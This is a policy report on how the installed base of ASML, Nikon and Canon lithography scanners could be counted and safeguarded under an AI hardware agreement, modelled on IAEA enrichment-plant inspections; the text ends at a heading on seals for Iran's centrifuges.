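# Safeguarding the world's installed EUV and DUV lithography machines

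## What lithography scanners do, and how many there are

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs that chipmakers later cut into chips. Every modern processor and memory chip, including the accelerators used to train and run AI models, goes through scanners dozens of times during manufacture. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* lists three firms that can build scanners: ASML of the Netherlands, and Nikon and Canon of Japan. Most scanners use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and ASML is their only commercial maker.

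Scanners are an obvious thing to count for governments that want to limit AI hardware by agreement, because very few firms make them and nobody mass-produces AI chips without them. The largest are also hard to move discreetly. Shipping one EUV machine takes 40 freight containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks, according to Neil Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*.

The agreement has to cover the installed base, meaning every scanner already delivered and still in existence, whether it is running, in storage or retired. An agreement that covered only new sales would be fairly simple to run, since one company's order book covers most of the market, but it would miss most of the machines. Nikon released the first DUV machine in 1988, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and ASML made its first delivery to China in the same year. Fabs, the factories that make chips on wafers, have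 been buying scanners ever since. A country could stop importing them on the day it signed and still own hundreds that can make AI chips. The number of machines the agreement must cover depends on which types can make AI chips, and that depends first on their optics.

### How a scanner prints a chip

A lithography scanner works much like an old slide projector, as The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* puts it. Light passes through a stencil and projects an image onto a surface. The stencil is the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip at four times its final size. The surface is a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.

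A laser or other light source illuminates a narrow strip of the mask. Projection optics shrink the strip's image and focus it on the wafer, which sits on a fast-moving stage. The mask and wafer slide in opposite directions, the mask four times as fast, so that the strip of light sweeps across the whole pattern. This sweep gives the scanner its name. Each sweep exposes one rectangular field, at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and the stage then moves the wafer into position for the next. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 80 to 100 fields. *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 paper by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, gives the throughput of ASML's NXT:1980Fi, a common DUV model in China, as 275 to 330 wafers an hour, which is one every 11 to 13 seconds.

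After the scanner exposes the resist, other machines wash away the softened areas, etch the silicon underneath with charged gas and, where the design calls for wiring, fill the grooves with metal. The wafer then gets a new coat of resist and returns to a scanner with a different mask. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a modern 7 nm logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. Each layer must line up precisely with the ones below it, and engineers call the alignment error overlay.

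DUV scanners get their light from gas lasers. Krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers emit at 248 nm and argon fluoride (ArF) lasers at 193 nm, and glass lenses can focus both wavelengths. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light, which a laser produces by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin per second. Almost every material, including glass, absorbs this light, so EUV scanners focus it with mirrors in a vacuum.

### The resolution formula

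The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the half-pitch, the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. It equals the sine of the cone's half-angle multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. In air the index is 1, so NA cannot exceed 1, and the best dry lenses reach about 0.93. Immersion lithography fills the gap with water, which has an index of about 1.44 for 193 nm light, so the same cone gives an NA of 0.93 × 1.44, or about 1.34. k1 covers everything else that affects the print, such as the resist, the shape of the illumination and corrections to the mask. For dense lines printed in a single exposure, k1 physically cannot go below 0.25.

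ASML's published specifications show how close each type of machine comes to that floor. The resolution for dry ArF comes from Ramish Zafar's *China Might Be 15 Years Behind US, ASML In Chipmaking*, and the apertures for immersion and EUV come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The remaining columns are calculated.

| Type | λ | NA | λ / NA | R at k1 = 0.25 | Published R | Implied k1 |
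| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry ArF (XT:1450) | 193 nm | 0.93 | 208 nm | 52 nm | 57 nm | 0.27 |
| Immersion ArF (NXT:1980i) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm | 36 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV (NXE series) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 41 nm | 10 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |

Both DUV rows are almost at the limit, so better resists or masks will improve a DUV scanner's single-exposure resolution very little. EUV cuts the wavelength fourteenfold, but its mirrors gather a much narrower cone of light than an immersion lens does, so λ/NA is only about 3.5 times smaller than in immersion DUV. ASML's newest EUV machines raise the numerical aperture to 0.55, which reduces λ/NA to about 25 nm.

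The label "7 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation and doesn't measure anything on the chip. The finest wiring in that generation repeats about every 40 nm, which is a half-pitch of 20 nm. An EUV scanner can print that in one exposure, but an immersion scanner cannot, because its limit for one exposure is a half-pitch of 38 nm.

### Multi-patterning

An immersion scanner can print wiring that repeats every 40 nm by using two exposures. The chipmaker divides the pattern between two masks, each holding every other line. The lines on each mask repeat every 80 nm, a half-pitch of 40 nm, which is just within an immersion scanner's reach. The fab exposes and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set into the gaps. In another version, the fab exposes once, deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line, and then removes the line, leaving two narrow ridges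 in its place. Repeating this process quadruples the original density. All of these methods are called multi-patterning.

Overlay error limits how fine a pattern the method can produce. If the second set of lines lands 2.5 nm off, the overlay ASML specifies for the NXT:1980i, a 20 nm gap loses an eighth of its width, which a fab can tolerate. The dry XT:1450 had an overlay of 7 nm, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *MIIT Overhypes Lithography Breakthrough*, so the same gap would lose about a third. The practical line between scanners that can and cannot make AI chips therefore falls within DUV, between immersion and dry machines, and depends on mechanical precision as much as on the resolution formula.

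The Chinese foundry SMIC has sold 7 nm chips since 2022 without a single EUV machine, but this requires more exposures. At 7 nm, DUV takes up to 34 patterning steps and EUV takes nine, according to Tom's Hardware's survey of ASML's roadmap. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, does with EUV. Each added step also creates another chance to spoil the chip. The Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. For SMIC's harder 5 nm process, Fedasiuk and Torres cite a yield as low as 20% and costs 40% to 50% above TSMC's. All of these figures are estimates. Fedasiuk and Torres, who want tighter controls on the machines, write that the economics would not be sound for most chip plants. Gilli,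 Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, also call the approach inefficient and hard to scale.

An agreement on AI hardware has to consider how many chips a determined state could make regardless of cost. Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that favours a ban on sales of immersion scanners to China, published an estimate in September 2026. They estimate that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator, as long as nothing else in the fab, including other equipment, limits production. The Singapore daily Lianhe Zaobao gives the details in *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. Huawei reportedly shipped about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, most of them with silicon that TSMC made before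 the sanctions. On the CTS estimate, eight scanners could have printed them all. The estimate comes from campaigners, but even if it is five times too high, 40 scanners would have been enough, out of a Chinese fleet of several hundred. Counting that fleet to within ten per cent would not be good enough, because the error could be tens of scanners.

A list of only EUV machines would not help. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* describes how even fabs that own EUV machines use them for the most critical layers and print the rest with DUV scanners (ArF, immersion and KrF). Every advanced fab therefore has DUV machines, and you cannot tell from a machine's type alone what it is printing.

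### The fleet by type, maker and region

EUV is the only type with a published total. In spring 2026, when US officials asked ASML whether an EUV machine had reached China, the company circulated a document in Washington stating that 314 machines were in use and 26 had been decommissioned, with none in China. Skye Jacobs reports these figures in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, relying on Bloomberg's reading of the document. The figures are ASML's own and depend on its claim to know where every EUV machine is. ASML shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025, equal to about 15% of the fleet in use, so the total will go out of date quickly. The reported figures include no breakdown by country beyond the zero for China.

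Sales figures for immersion scanners are good, but figures for how many are installed are much weaker. ASML accounts for about 90% of shipments, and Nikon makes nearly all the others. ASML sold 129 immersion machines in 2024 and 131 in 2025, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has told analysts to expect about 130 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. Shanghai Aishengna, a new, state-owned Chinese maker, planned around five immersion machines for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. ASML's and Nikon's records will not include those machines.

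The rest of the DUV fleet is larger and gets much less attention. Of the 374 DUV machines that ASML shipped in 2024, 245 were less capable types, including dry ArF and KrF. Nikon and Canon also sell such machines. Canon has no immersion scanner, so it is relevant to an agreement only if the agreement covers these older types.

ASML's *Strategic report*, in its 2025 annual report, lists 535 "system sales in units" and net sales of €32.7 billion for the year. ASML also makes inspection equipment, including a multi-beam electron tool described in the same report, so 535 is best read as an upper limit on the number of scanners it sold.

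| Type | ASML shipments | Published total in existence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV | 48 in 2025 | 314 in use, 26 decommissioned (ASML) |
| Immersion DUV | 129 in 2024; 131 in 2025; about 130 expected in 2026 | Partial estimates for China only |
| Dry ArF, KrF and other DUV | 245 in 2024 | None separate from other equipment |

ASML reports its sales by region, but these figures are a poor guide to where the machines are. China accounted for 41% of its system sales by value in 2024 and 33% in 2025, then 19% and 14% in the first two quarters of 2026. The Hindustan Times puts China at 19% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which implies either a rebound in the third quarter or a different base. The CTS estimate for immersion machines alone is much higher, with China's share of ASML's shipments rising from 26% in 2022 to between 60% and 70% from early 2024 to early 2026. The two series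 are compatible because China buys no EUV machines. These cost $150 million to $400 million each, so China's share by value is far below its share of immersion units. The fall to 14% is therefore not a sign that Chinese fabs had stopped adding scanners.

If CTS is right, Chinese-owned fabs bought 179 of the 260 immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2024 and 2025. ASML has said that deliveries to China in 2024 were high partly because it was filling orders delayed by supply problems. The Netherlands began requiring an export licence for the NXT:2000i and better models in September 2023, and for the NXT:1970i and 1980i a year later, though it can still approve individual sales of the 1980i.

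### Conflicting counts for China

Press reports and policy papers from 2023 to 2026 variously put the number of scanners in China at more than 300, at least 340, about 350 and about 1,400. Tracing each figure to its source resolves most of the apparent disagreement.

The CTS estimate, the best documented, is that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 ASML immersion scanners between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. These include about 270 of the NXT:1980i, 28 of more advanced models and about 45 older ones. The estimate excludes foreign-owned fabs in China. It also doesn't subtract machines that have since been retired or left the country, so the number still at work in Chinese-owned fabs could be lower.

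Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but warns that nobody can rebuild the yearly figures from ASML's accounts. The accounts do allow a check on scale, since the 90 machines counted for China in 2024 and the 89 in 2025 fit within worldwide sales of 129 and 131. Fedasiuk and Torres also arrive at close to 90 for 2024, but they apply a 70% Chinese share to the 129, so their figure is only as good as that share. Press reports also disagree about which models the 28 advanced machines are. Lianhe Zaobao lists them as NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, while Tom's Hardware lists 22 of the NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. A verification body's register of individual machines would need to have the models right, because they differ in capability and in how export law treats them.

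The Hindustan Times reports "at least 340" machines, citing "one estimate", and says the number has more than doubled since the end of 2023. This is very probably the same estimate as the 343 figure, because subtracting the 179 machines of 2024 and 2025 from 343 leaves at most 164 for the end of 2023, which fits "more than double". But the newspaper calls them "DUV machines" and omits the word "immersion", which makes the figure appear to cover the whole DUV fleet.

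IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a Dutch summary of reporting by the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, gives the figure of more than 300 without a source. It says Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion worth of the machines between 2024 and early 2026. CTS gives more than $13 billion for 2024 and 2025, so the 300 is probably also the CTS figure, rounded down. However, IO+ describes the machines as "running in Chinese fabs", while CTS counted them as imported. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein, similarly describes an estimated 350 as in operation, without a source. These three or four numbers should not count as independent confirmation of one another.

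The figure of about 1,400 ASML machines in China includes metrology machines as well as lithography machines. In November 2023 Shen Bo, who heads ASML's business in China, told TMTPost (2023) that by the end of the year the company would have installed "nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in China". ASML didn't say how many were metrology machines, which measure wafers but don't print on them, and the lithography machines include every DUV type. Within weeks, Amanda Liang and Hsiao wrote only of "ASML machines" in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*. Another figure from the same period, 600 DUV machines in China by 2025, came from a mistranslation of ASML's target for yearly production capacity worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* carries a correction in its text.

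| Figure | Origin | What it covers | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 343 | CTS, September 2026 | ASML immersion scanners imported by Chinese-owned fabs, 2012 to early 2026 | Foreign-owned fabs; Nikon; dry DUV; any deduction for retired machines |
| At least 340 | Unnamed estimate in the Hindustan Times, very probably CTS | "DUV machines", in fact probably immersion only | As above |
| More than 300 | IO+, probably from CTS | DUV machines "running" in Chinese fabs | As above |
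| About 350 | @lithos_graphein, no source given | Advanced scanners in operation | Unclear |
| Nearly 1,400 | ASML's China head, November 2023 | All ASML lithography and metrology machines installed in China | Nikon and Canon; everything since 2023 |

The large and small figures are consistent. According to the CTS numbers, Chinese-owned fabs had imported at most 164 immersion scanners by the end of 2023, about 12% of ASML's nearly 1,400 machines. The other 1,240 or so were dry ArF and KrF scanners, measuring tools, and any machines in foreign-owned fabs. ASML has not said how many of each there were.

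Customs data don't solve the problem, because the category "lithography machine" can cover very different equipment. China imported 406 lithography machines in 2021 for $1.141 billion, an average of $2.8 million each, according to a market-research vendor's page, CRI's *Research Report on China's Lithography Machine Import 2023-2032*. CTS's own totals imply a price of more than $70 million for an NXT:1980i. Most of the 406 must have been cheap, old or simple equipment, but a customs count would give each the same weight as a scanner that can print AI chips.

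### What the counts leave out

These figures give no separate count for several parts of the fleet. The CTS count leaves out immersion scanners in foreign-owned fabs in China, while ASML's figure includes them without listing them separately. Neither includes Nikon's immersion machines, although CTS calls for any export ban to cover them. Dry ArF and KrF scanners in China have no figure of their own. For immersion and other DUV machines in the rest of the world, ASML's yearly shipments show how many machines are added, but calculating the number installed also requires a record of how many have gone out of use.

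The largest gap in the counts is machines that have left their original fabs. ASML can count its decommissioned EUV machines, but the DUV counts include no equivalent figure, and used scanners are actively traded. A DUV machine that left its first fab ten years ago may have been scrapped or kept for spare parts, or it may be printing wafers for an owner who doesn't appear in any of the sales figures.

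## How the IAEA safeguards enrichment plants, and what carries over to scanners

Accounting for a scanner that has dropped out of the sales records resembles a familiar problem for nuclear inspectors, who must establish that nobody has removed a few dozen kilograms of uranium from plants that handle thousands of tonnes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this through safeguards, under which states declare the nuclear material they hold and inspectors check those declarations on site.

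Of the sites the IAEA inspects, uranium enrichment plants have the most in common with chip fabs. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need fuel with up to 5%. An enrichment plant raises the share by passing uranium hexafluoride gas through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into cascades. The plant takes in natural uranium as feed and puts out enriched product and depleted leftovers, called tails. The same centrifuges can make low-enriched uranium for reactors or, with different piping or repeated passes, high-enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), which can be used in a bomb. Scanners are similarly dual-use, since a fab can print phone chips and AI accelerators on the same machine.

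### A year at a declared plant

A state must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build an enrichment plant. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers, lists what the agency's design questionnaire asks for, including the plant's capacity, expected yearly throughput, flow diagrams, storage arrangements and expected measurement errors. Inspectors visit during construction and walk through the building to look for features missing from the plans. They can repeat these checks for as long as the plant exists. They draw up a list of essential equipment, which includes the centrifuges, vacuum pumps and specialised power supplies. Until inspectors confirm that this equipment is gone or no longer works, the IAEA treats the plant as capable of enriching uranium, even if it shut down years ago.

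Once the plant is running, most of the inspectors' work concerns steel cylinders. Feed arrives in cylinders of about 14 tonnes, and product leaves in smaller ones. Inspectors usually come once a month to weigh some of the cylinders, measure the radiation from them and take samples for a laboratory. They aim to have the whole declared flow available for checking and to check at least 20% of it, chosen at random.

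Some operators also make "mailbox" declarations. The operator reports each cylinder to an address that the IAEA controls, typically within a day of filling or disconnecting it, and cannot retract the entry. The cylinder then stays in a set place for a set time in case inspectors arrive and select it for checking. An operator would have to falsify an entry before knowing whether inspectors will check it, so the IAEA can get the same assurance from fewer days on site.

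Once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, and inspectors verify it. Stopping the centrifuges for this would cost too much, so inspectors may watch the operator replace the cylinders connected to the cascades with ones they have already checked, which frees the others for checking. The accounts then close with an equation from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

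MUF is material unaccounted for, PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that left, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 5,000 kg of uranium-235, receives 42,000 kg in about 6,000 tonnes of natural uranium, ships out 41,500 kg in product and tails, and measures 5,450 kg at the end. Its MUF is 50 kg.

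That 50 kg may never have left the plant. Scales and laboratory tests have errors, and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes, where it is hard to measure. The glossary gives the expected uncertainty of a material balance at an enrichment plant as 0.2% (one standard deviation). On a throughput of 42,000 kg, this is 84 kg, so a MUF of 50 kg is unremarkable.

An operator could also bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and take it away without affecting the accounts for declared uranium. To detect this, inspectors have to see the cascades. Governments argued for years about whether to let them, because centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and could help another state build a bomb.

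*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reconstructs that argument from American, British and German government documents. Disagreement, especially over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach for more than a decade, until the Hexapartite project produced one in the early 1980s. Even the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany, which ran a joint enrichment programme, struggled to agree with one another. By late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would settle inspection terms for the Almelo plant without them.

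The project settled on limited access, under which inspectors may enter the cascade halls unannounced, but only a limited number of times. The plant's operator may set their route and hide sensitive equipment, provided that the inspectors can still see the pipework. They compare the pipework with the declared design and look for new valves, altered connections and places where someone could feed in or withdraw gas. Walker concludes that this approach, along with the non-proliferation value of the three countries' partnership, probably justified the delay.

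Inspectors can also wipe surfaces in the halls with cloths to collect microscopic particles of escaped uranium. A laboratory can then measure the proportion of uranium-235 in the particles. According to the IAEA guide, inspectors have used this environmental sampling since 1996 to find enrichment above the declared level. The samples can contain traces of material that left the plant before the inspectors arrived, which a count of cylinders would miss.

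Between visits, the IAEA can rely on instruments. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* describes a monitor that measures the 186 keV gamma rays from uranium-235 and combines this reading with the pressure and temperature of the gas to calculate enrichment. The IAEA first installed one in 2016, at Natanz in Iran, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor*. Uranium deposits inside the pipe emit the same gamma rays as the gas and can distort the result. The units cover all of the "declared" gas in the main pipes, according to *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*. A more basic limit is that they cannot measure gas that bypasses those pipes, so inspectors still have to look for undeclared connections.

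### Significant quantities and deadlines

The IAEA bases its detection goals on the material and time needed to make one bomb. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, including material lost in manufacturing. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components, assuming it has already built and tested the necessary facilities. The timeliness goal is the target time for detecting an abrupt diversion. The quantities and conversion times below are from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals are from the 2001 edition.

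| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unirradiated plutonium or high-enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

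These are default goals. The IAEA can allow more time where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, and it now draws up a separate plan for each state.

For accountancy, the 2001 glossary sets the "high" probability of detection at 90% and the "low" one at 20%, and it usually limits false alarms to 5%. The plant in the example above cannot meet the high standard for one significant quantity on its yearly balance alone. With a standard deviation of 84 kg, the alarm level has to be about 138 kg to keep false alarms to 5%. The real loss would then have to be about 246 kg, more than three times the 75 kg significant quantity, to trigger the alarm 90% of the time. This is one reason the IAEA also checks individual cylinders, visits the halls and installs instruments.

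A yearly inventory would also be far too slow to detect a large commercial plant switching some of its capacity to weapons-grade uranium. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated that if the operator reconfigured one of the plant's eight equal units, the plant could make 17 significant quantities a month, using ten days' worth of stored reactor-grade product and the continuing output of the other seven units. They propose unattended instruments that would alert the IAEA quickly, but warn that these must have extremely low false alarm rates.

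### Counting machines instead of uranium

Centrifuges are on the essential equipment list, but the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium. This works because uranium passes through every stage from mine to weapon, and its isotopic composition shows how far it has been enriched.

Silicon wafers have neither advantage. A blank wafer is an ordinary commercial product, and the same kind of wafer can become a phone processor or an AI accelerator. Scanners also don't collect anything like enriched uranium dust on their surfaces. The pattern on a wafer is the product itself, so an inspector who finds AI chips on half-finished wafers has good evidence, but only of what is in the fab that day. Once the wafers and masks have left, swiping the scanner would reveal nothing about them.

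A verification body could try to keep a balance of exposures by taking the number a scanner recorded and subtracting those needed for declared wafers, test wafers and repeated steps. The balance would rarely come to zero, because fabs have legitimate reasons to expose wafers they never sell. If one EUV scanner makes 1.35 million exposures a year and each finished wafer needs 15, an unexplained 1% is enough for 900 wafers. At 30 good large dies per wafer, each of which becomes one chip, that is 27,000 dies. The body would also depend on data from a machine the fab controls.

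Accounting for the machines themselves is much easier. The IAEA distinguishes bulk material, such as gas or powder, from items that inspectors can identify one by one, such as fuel assemblies. It expects some material unaccounted for (MUF) at a plant that handles bulk material, but at a plant that holds only items, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Scanners are items, so if a fab had 12 at the start of the year, received two and shipped out one, it should have 13. Measurement error can't explain a count of 12.

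The count would be much less informative if inspectors checked only that each scanner's cabinet was in place. The IAEA designs its measurements to detect three kinds of falsification, and each has a counterpart for scanners. A gross defect, where all or most of the material is missing, corresponds to a missing scanner or an empty shell. A partial defect would be a scanner without its light source or projection optics, which someone could have taken as parts for another machine. A bias defect is the repeated removal of very small amounts, which in a fab would mean printing a few undeclared wafers at a time. A register that lists the serial numbers of the modules as well as the machine would help inspectors detect missing parts but not undeclared wafers.

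Cheats can also borrow material from another site during an inspection, or replace real material with dummies. Borrowing would be much harder with scanners, because an EUV machine is far too large to move between fabs overnight.

There is a legal precedent for safeguarding equipment. Most states with IAEA safeguards have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all of their nuclear material. But the IAEA's statute, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), also allows safeguards on equipment and facilities. Under an item-specific agreement, a state accepts safeguards only on the items it names, and inspectors look for misuse as well as diversion. An agreement on scanners would be closer to an item-specific agreement than to a comprehensive one.

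| At an enrichment plant | For scanners | How well it carries over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design information, checked on site | A register entry for each scanner, with its model, serial number, modules and position in the fab | Well. The maker's sales records offer a second source |
| Material balance | A balance of machines: opening count, arrivals, departures, closing count | Better than for uranium, because it should come to zero |
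| Yearly physical inventory | A visit to identify every machine and its main modules | Well, though stored and dismantled machines take more work |
| Unannounced access to cascade halls | Unannounced access to the fab floor | Likely to cause the same dispute over secrets |
| Environmental swipes | Nothing equivalent; inspectors could examine the masks and wafers present | Poorly. There is no lasting trace |
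| Enrichment monitors | Data on the scanner's exposures | Partly. The data can show activity without showing what the chips are for |
| Essential equipment list | Modules without which a scanner cannot print | Well. A retired scanner stays on the register until inspectors confirm that it no longer works |

Access to fabs could cause a worse dispute than the one over enrichment plants that the Hexapartite project settled. In a fab, the scanner's design belongs to its maker, the manufacturing process to the chipmaker, and the pattern on the wafer often to a customer. All three have secrets to protect from inspectors, and possibly from one another. Fixing inspectors' routes and covering equipment, as the IAEA does, would still help, because an inspector can read a serial number without learning how a fab sets up its process. Checking what the machine prints would be much more intrusive.

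Cost is a further obstacle. The IAEA guide advises designers to leave space, power and cabling for safeguards equipment because adding it later is difficult and expensive. The Idaho National Laboratory, introducing its own guide for designers, also describes past retrofits as costly. Every monitoring device on scanners already installed would be a retrofit, in a clean room where any interruption reduces the owner's production.

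### Machines that nobody declares

Nuclear safeguards have failed most often at sites that inspectors did not know about. Baker (2023) reviewed this record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. An earlier version of the IAEA system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including in Iraq, although each weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system, which adds wider inspection rights under an additional protocol. National intelligence agencies also voluntarily give inspectors tips about where to look.

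States with an additional protocol also report exports of certain nuclear equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them. A similar rule would work unusually well for scanners because almost every scanner capable of making AI chips came from ASML or Nikon, whereas a state can mine its own uranium and build its own centrifuges. The two companies' records should allow a verification body to list the machines before any government declares them, although no comparable list exists for the world's uranium. The body could then ask where each machine went.

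The list will miss Chinese-made immersion scanners, and it may not show where machines went after their first owners sold them. So a zero balance in every declared fab would not prove that every scanner is in a declared fab.

Baker compares nuclear material with AI chips. He expects states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they give AI security a low priority. Scanners may be easier than chips to verify at a cost states would accept, because China has hundreds of immersion scanners but far more AI chips.

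### What one diverted scanner could make

Setting a significant quantity for scanners requires a rough estimate of how many AI chips one machine can make in a year. This is the number of wafers the machine exposes per hour, multiplied by the hours it runs per year, divided by the number of times each wafer has to go through it, and multiplied by the number of good dies on each finished wafer.

An EUV scanner that exposes 220 wafers an hour and works 70% of the year, or 6,132 hours, makes about 1.35 million exposures a year. If each wafer needs 15 EUV layers, that is enough for about 90,000 wafers, or 2.7 million large dies at 30 good dies a wafer. The hourly rate, the share of the year worked and the number of layers are assumptions. The figure of 30 good dies is close to the 32 that would be left from 80 full-size dies at SMIC's reported 7 nm yield of 40%.

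The same calculation for immersion DUV can use more published figures: 275 wafers an hour, the low end of the range for the NXT:1980Fi, and 34 patterning steps for a 7 nm chip. The last column below is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that all 80 lithography steps run on a single immersion machine, although a real fab would use cheaper scanners for many of them, and a yield of 20%, the lowest reported for SMIC's 5 nm process.

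| | EUV | Immersion DUV | Immersion DUV, pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers an hour | 220 (assumed) | 275 | 275 |
| Share of the year in use | 70% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) |
| Exposures a year | 1.35 million | 1.69 million | 1.69 million |
| Exposures per finished wafer | 15 (assumed) | 34 | 80 |
| Finished wafers a year | 90,000 | 50,000 | 21,000 |
| Good large dies per wafer | 30 | 30 | 16 |
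| Good large dies a year | 2.7 million | 1.5 million | 340,000 |

The result is sensitive to the number of exposures per wafer. If we assume nine EUV steps, as reported for a 7 nm chip, instead of 15, the EUV total rises to 4.5 million dies. If each accelerator uses two dies, the pessimistic case comes to about 170,000 accelerators a year, which is compatible with the CTS estimate of "more than 100,000" for one NXT:1980i. The middle column comes to about 750,000. These estimates are rough, since two reasonable sets of inputs give results that differ by a factor of four, but one machine's output matters in both cases.

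A scanner cannot make chips without the rest of a fab, and the finished dies then need packaging and memory. An EUV scanner also needs DUV scanners. If each wafer in the EUV example had 50 further layers printed on DUV machines, about three immersion scanners would have to run full-time to keep up.

A state that wanted a secret fab would therefore have to hide several scanners and a lot of other equipment. It would be simpler to add one undeclared scanner to a fab that already had everything else, or to run a declared scanner on undeclared wafers. For this reason, the table gives an upper limit on the output of a single diverted machine, and the actual output depends on where the machine is installed.

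### Setting a significant quantity and a deadline

The nuclear definition starts from one bomb, but AI chips have no such natural unit. The parties to an agreement would have to choose a number of accelerators per year that they were unwilling to miss, and divide it by the annual output of one scanner. If the number is 100,000, one immersion scanner is enough on any of the estimates above, and so is one EUV scanner. If it is a million, one EUV scanner is still enough, but it would take two immersion scanners on the middle estimate, six on the pessimistic one and up to ten on the CTS figure.

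The choice has a large effect on the number of machines inspectors must check. If r machines are missing from a declared fleet of N, and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is:

P = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If only one machine is missing, the formula simplifies to n/N, so a 90% chance of detection requires checking 90% of the fleet, or 309 of the 343 immersion scanners that CTS counts in Chinese-owned fabs. If ten are missing, checking 70 gives the same chance.

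The stricter goal still looks practical. A fab can have many scanners in one building, so a single visit can cover a large share of the sample. Checking every machine also avoids disputes over whose estimate of output is right. One scanner is therefore a sensible significant quantity for both EUV and immersion machines, but less so for the less precise dry DUV scanners.

How quickly inspectors must detect cheating depends on the form it takes. Someone who removes a scanner has to dismantle it, ship it, reassemble it in a working fab and then pattern dozens of layers on a wafer to make the first chips. This probably takes months, roughly comparable to the conversion time of three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A full count every three months would therefore have a fair chance of revealing that a scanner was missing before it had made many chips.

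Misusing a scanner in place involves no such delay. The fab only has to load different masks, and the chips are ready as soon as the wafers have passed through the line. By the estimates above, a month of undetected misuse would produce about 225,000 large dies on an EUV scanner and 125,000 on an immersion scanner. The quarterly count would miss this because every machine would still be in its place.

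## Seals and cameras on Iran's centrifuges, and on a scanner

A count every three months leaves long gaps between visits. Nuclear inspectors cover such gaps with seals and cameras, which give them "continuity of knowledge", a record showing that nobody has moved or altered an item since they last checked it. As long as the record is unbroken, they don't have to identify and measure the item again. At most nuclear sites, the items are containers of uranium or plutonium. In Iran, inspectors kept the same kind of record for about five years from January 2016, covering centrifuges, including those in storage, and parts for new ones. That makes Iran the closest nuclear precedent for monitoring scanners.

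### Centrifuges in storage

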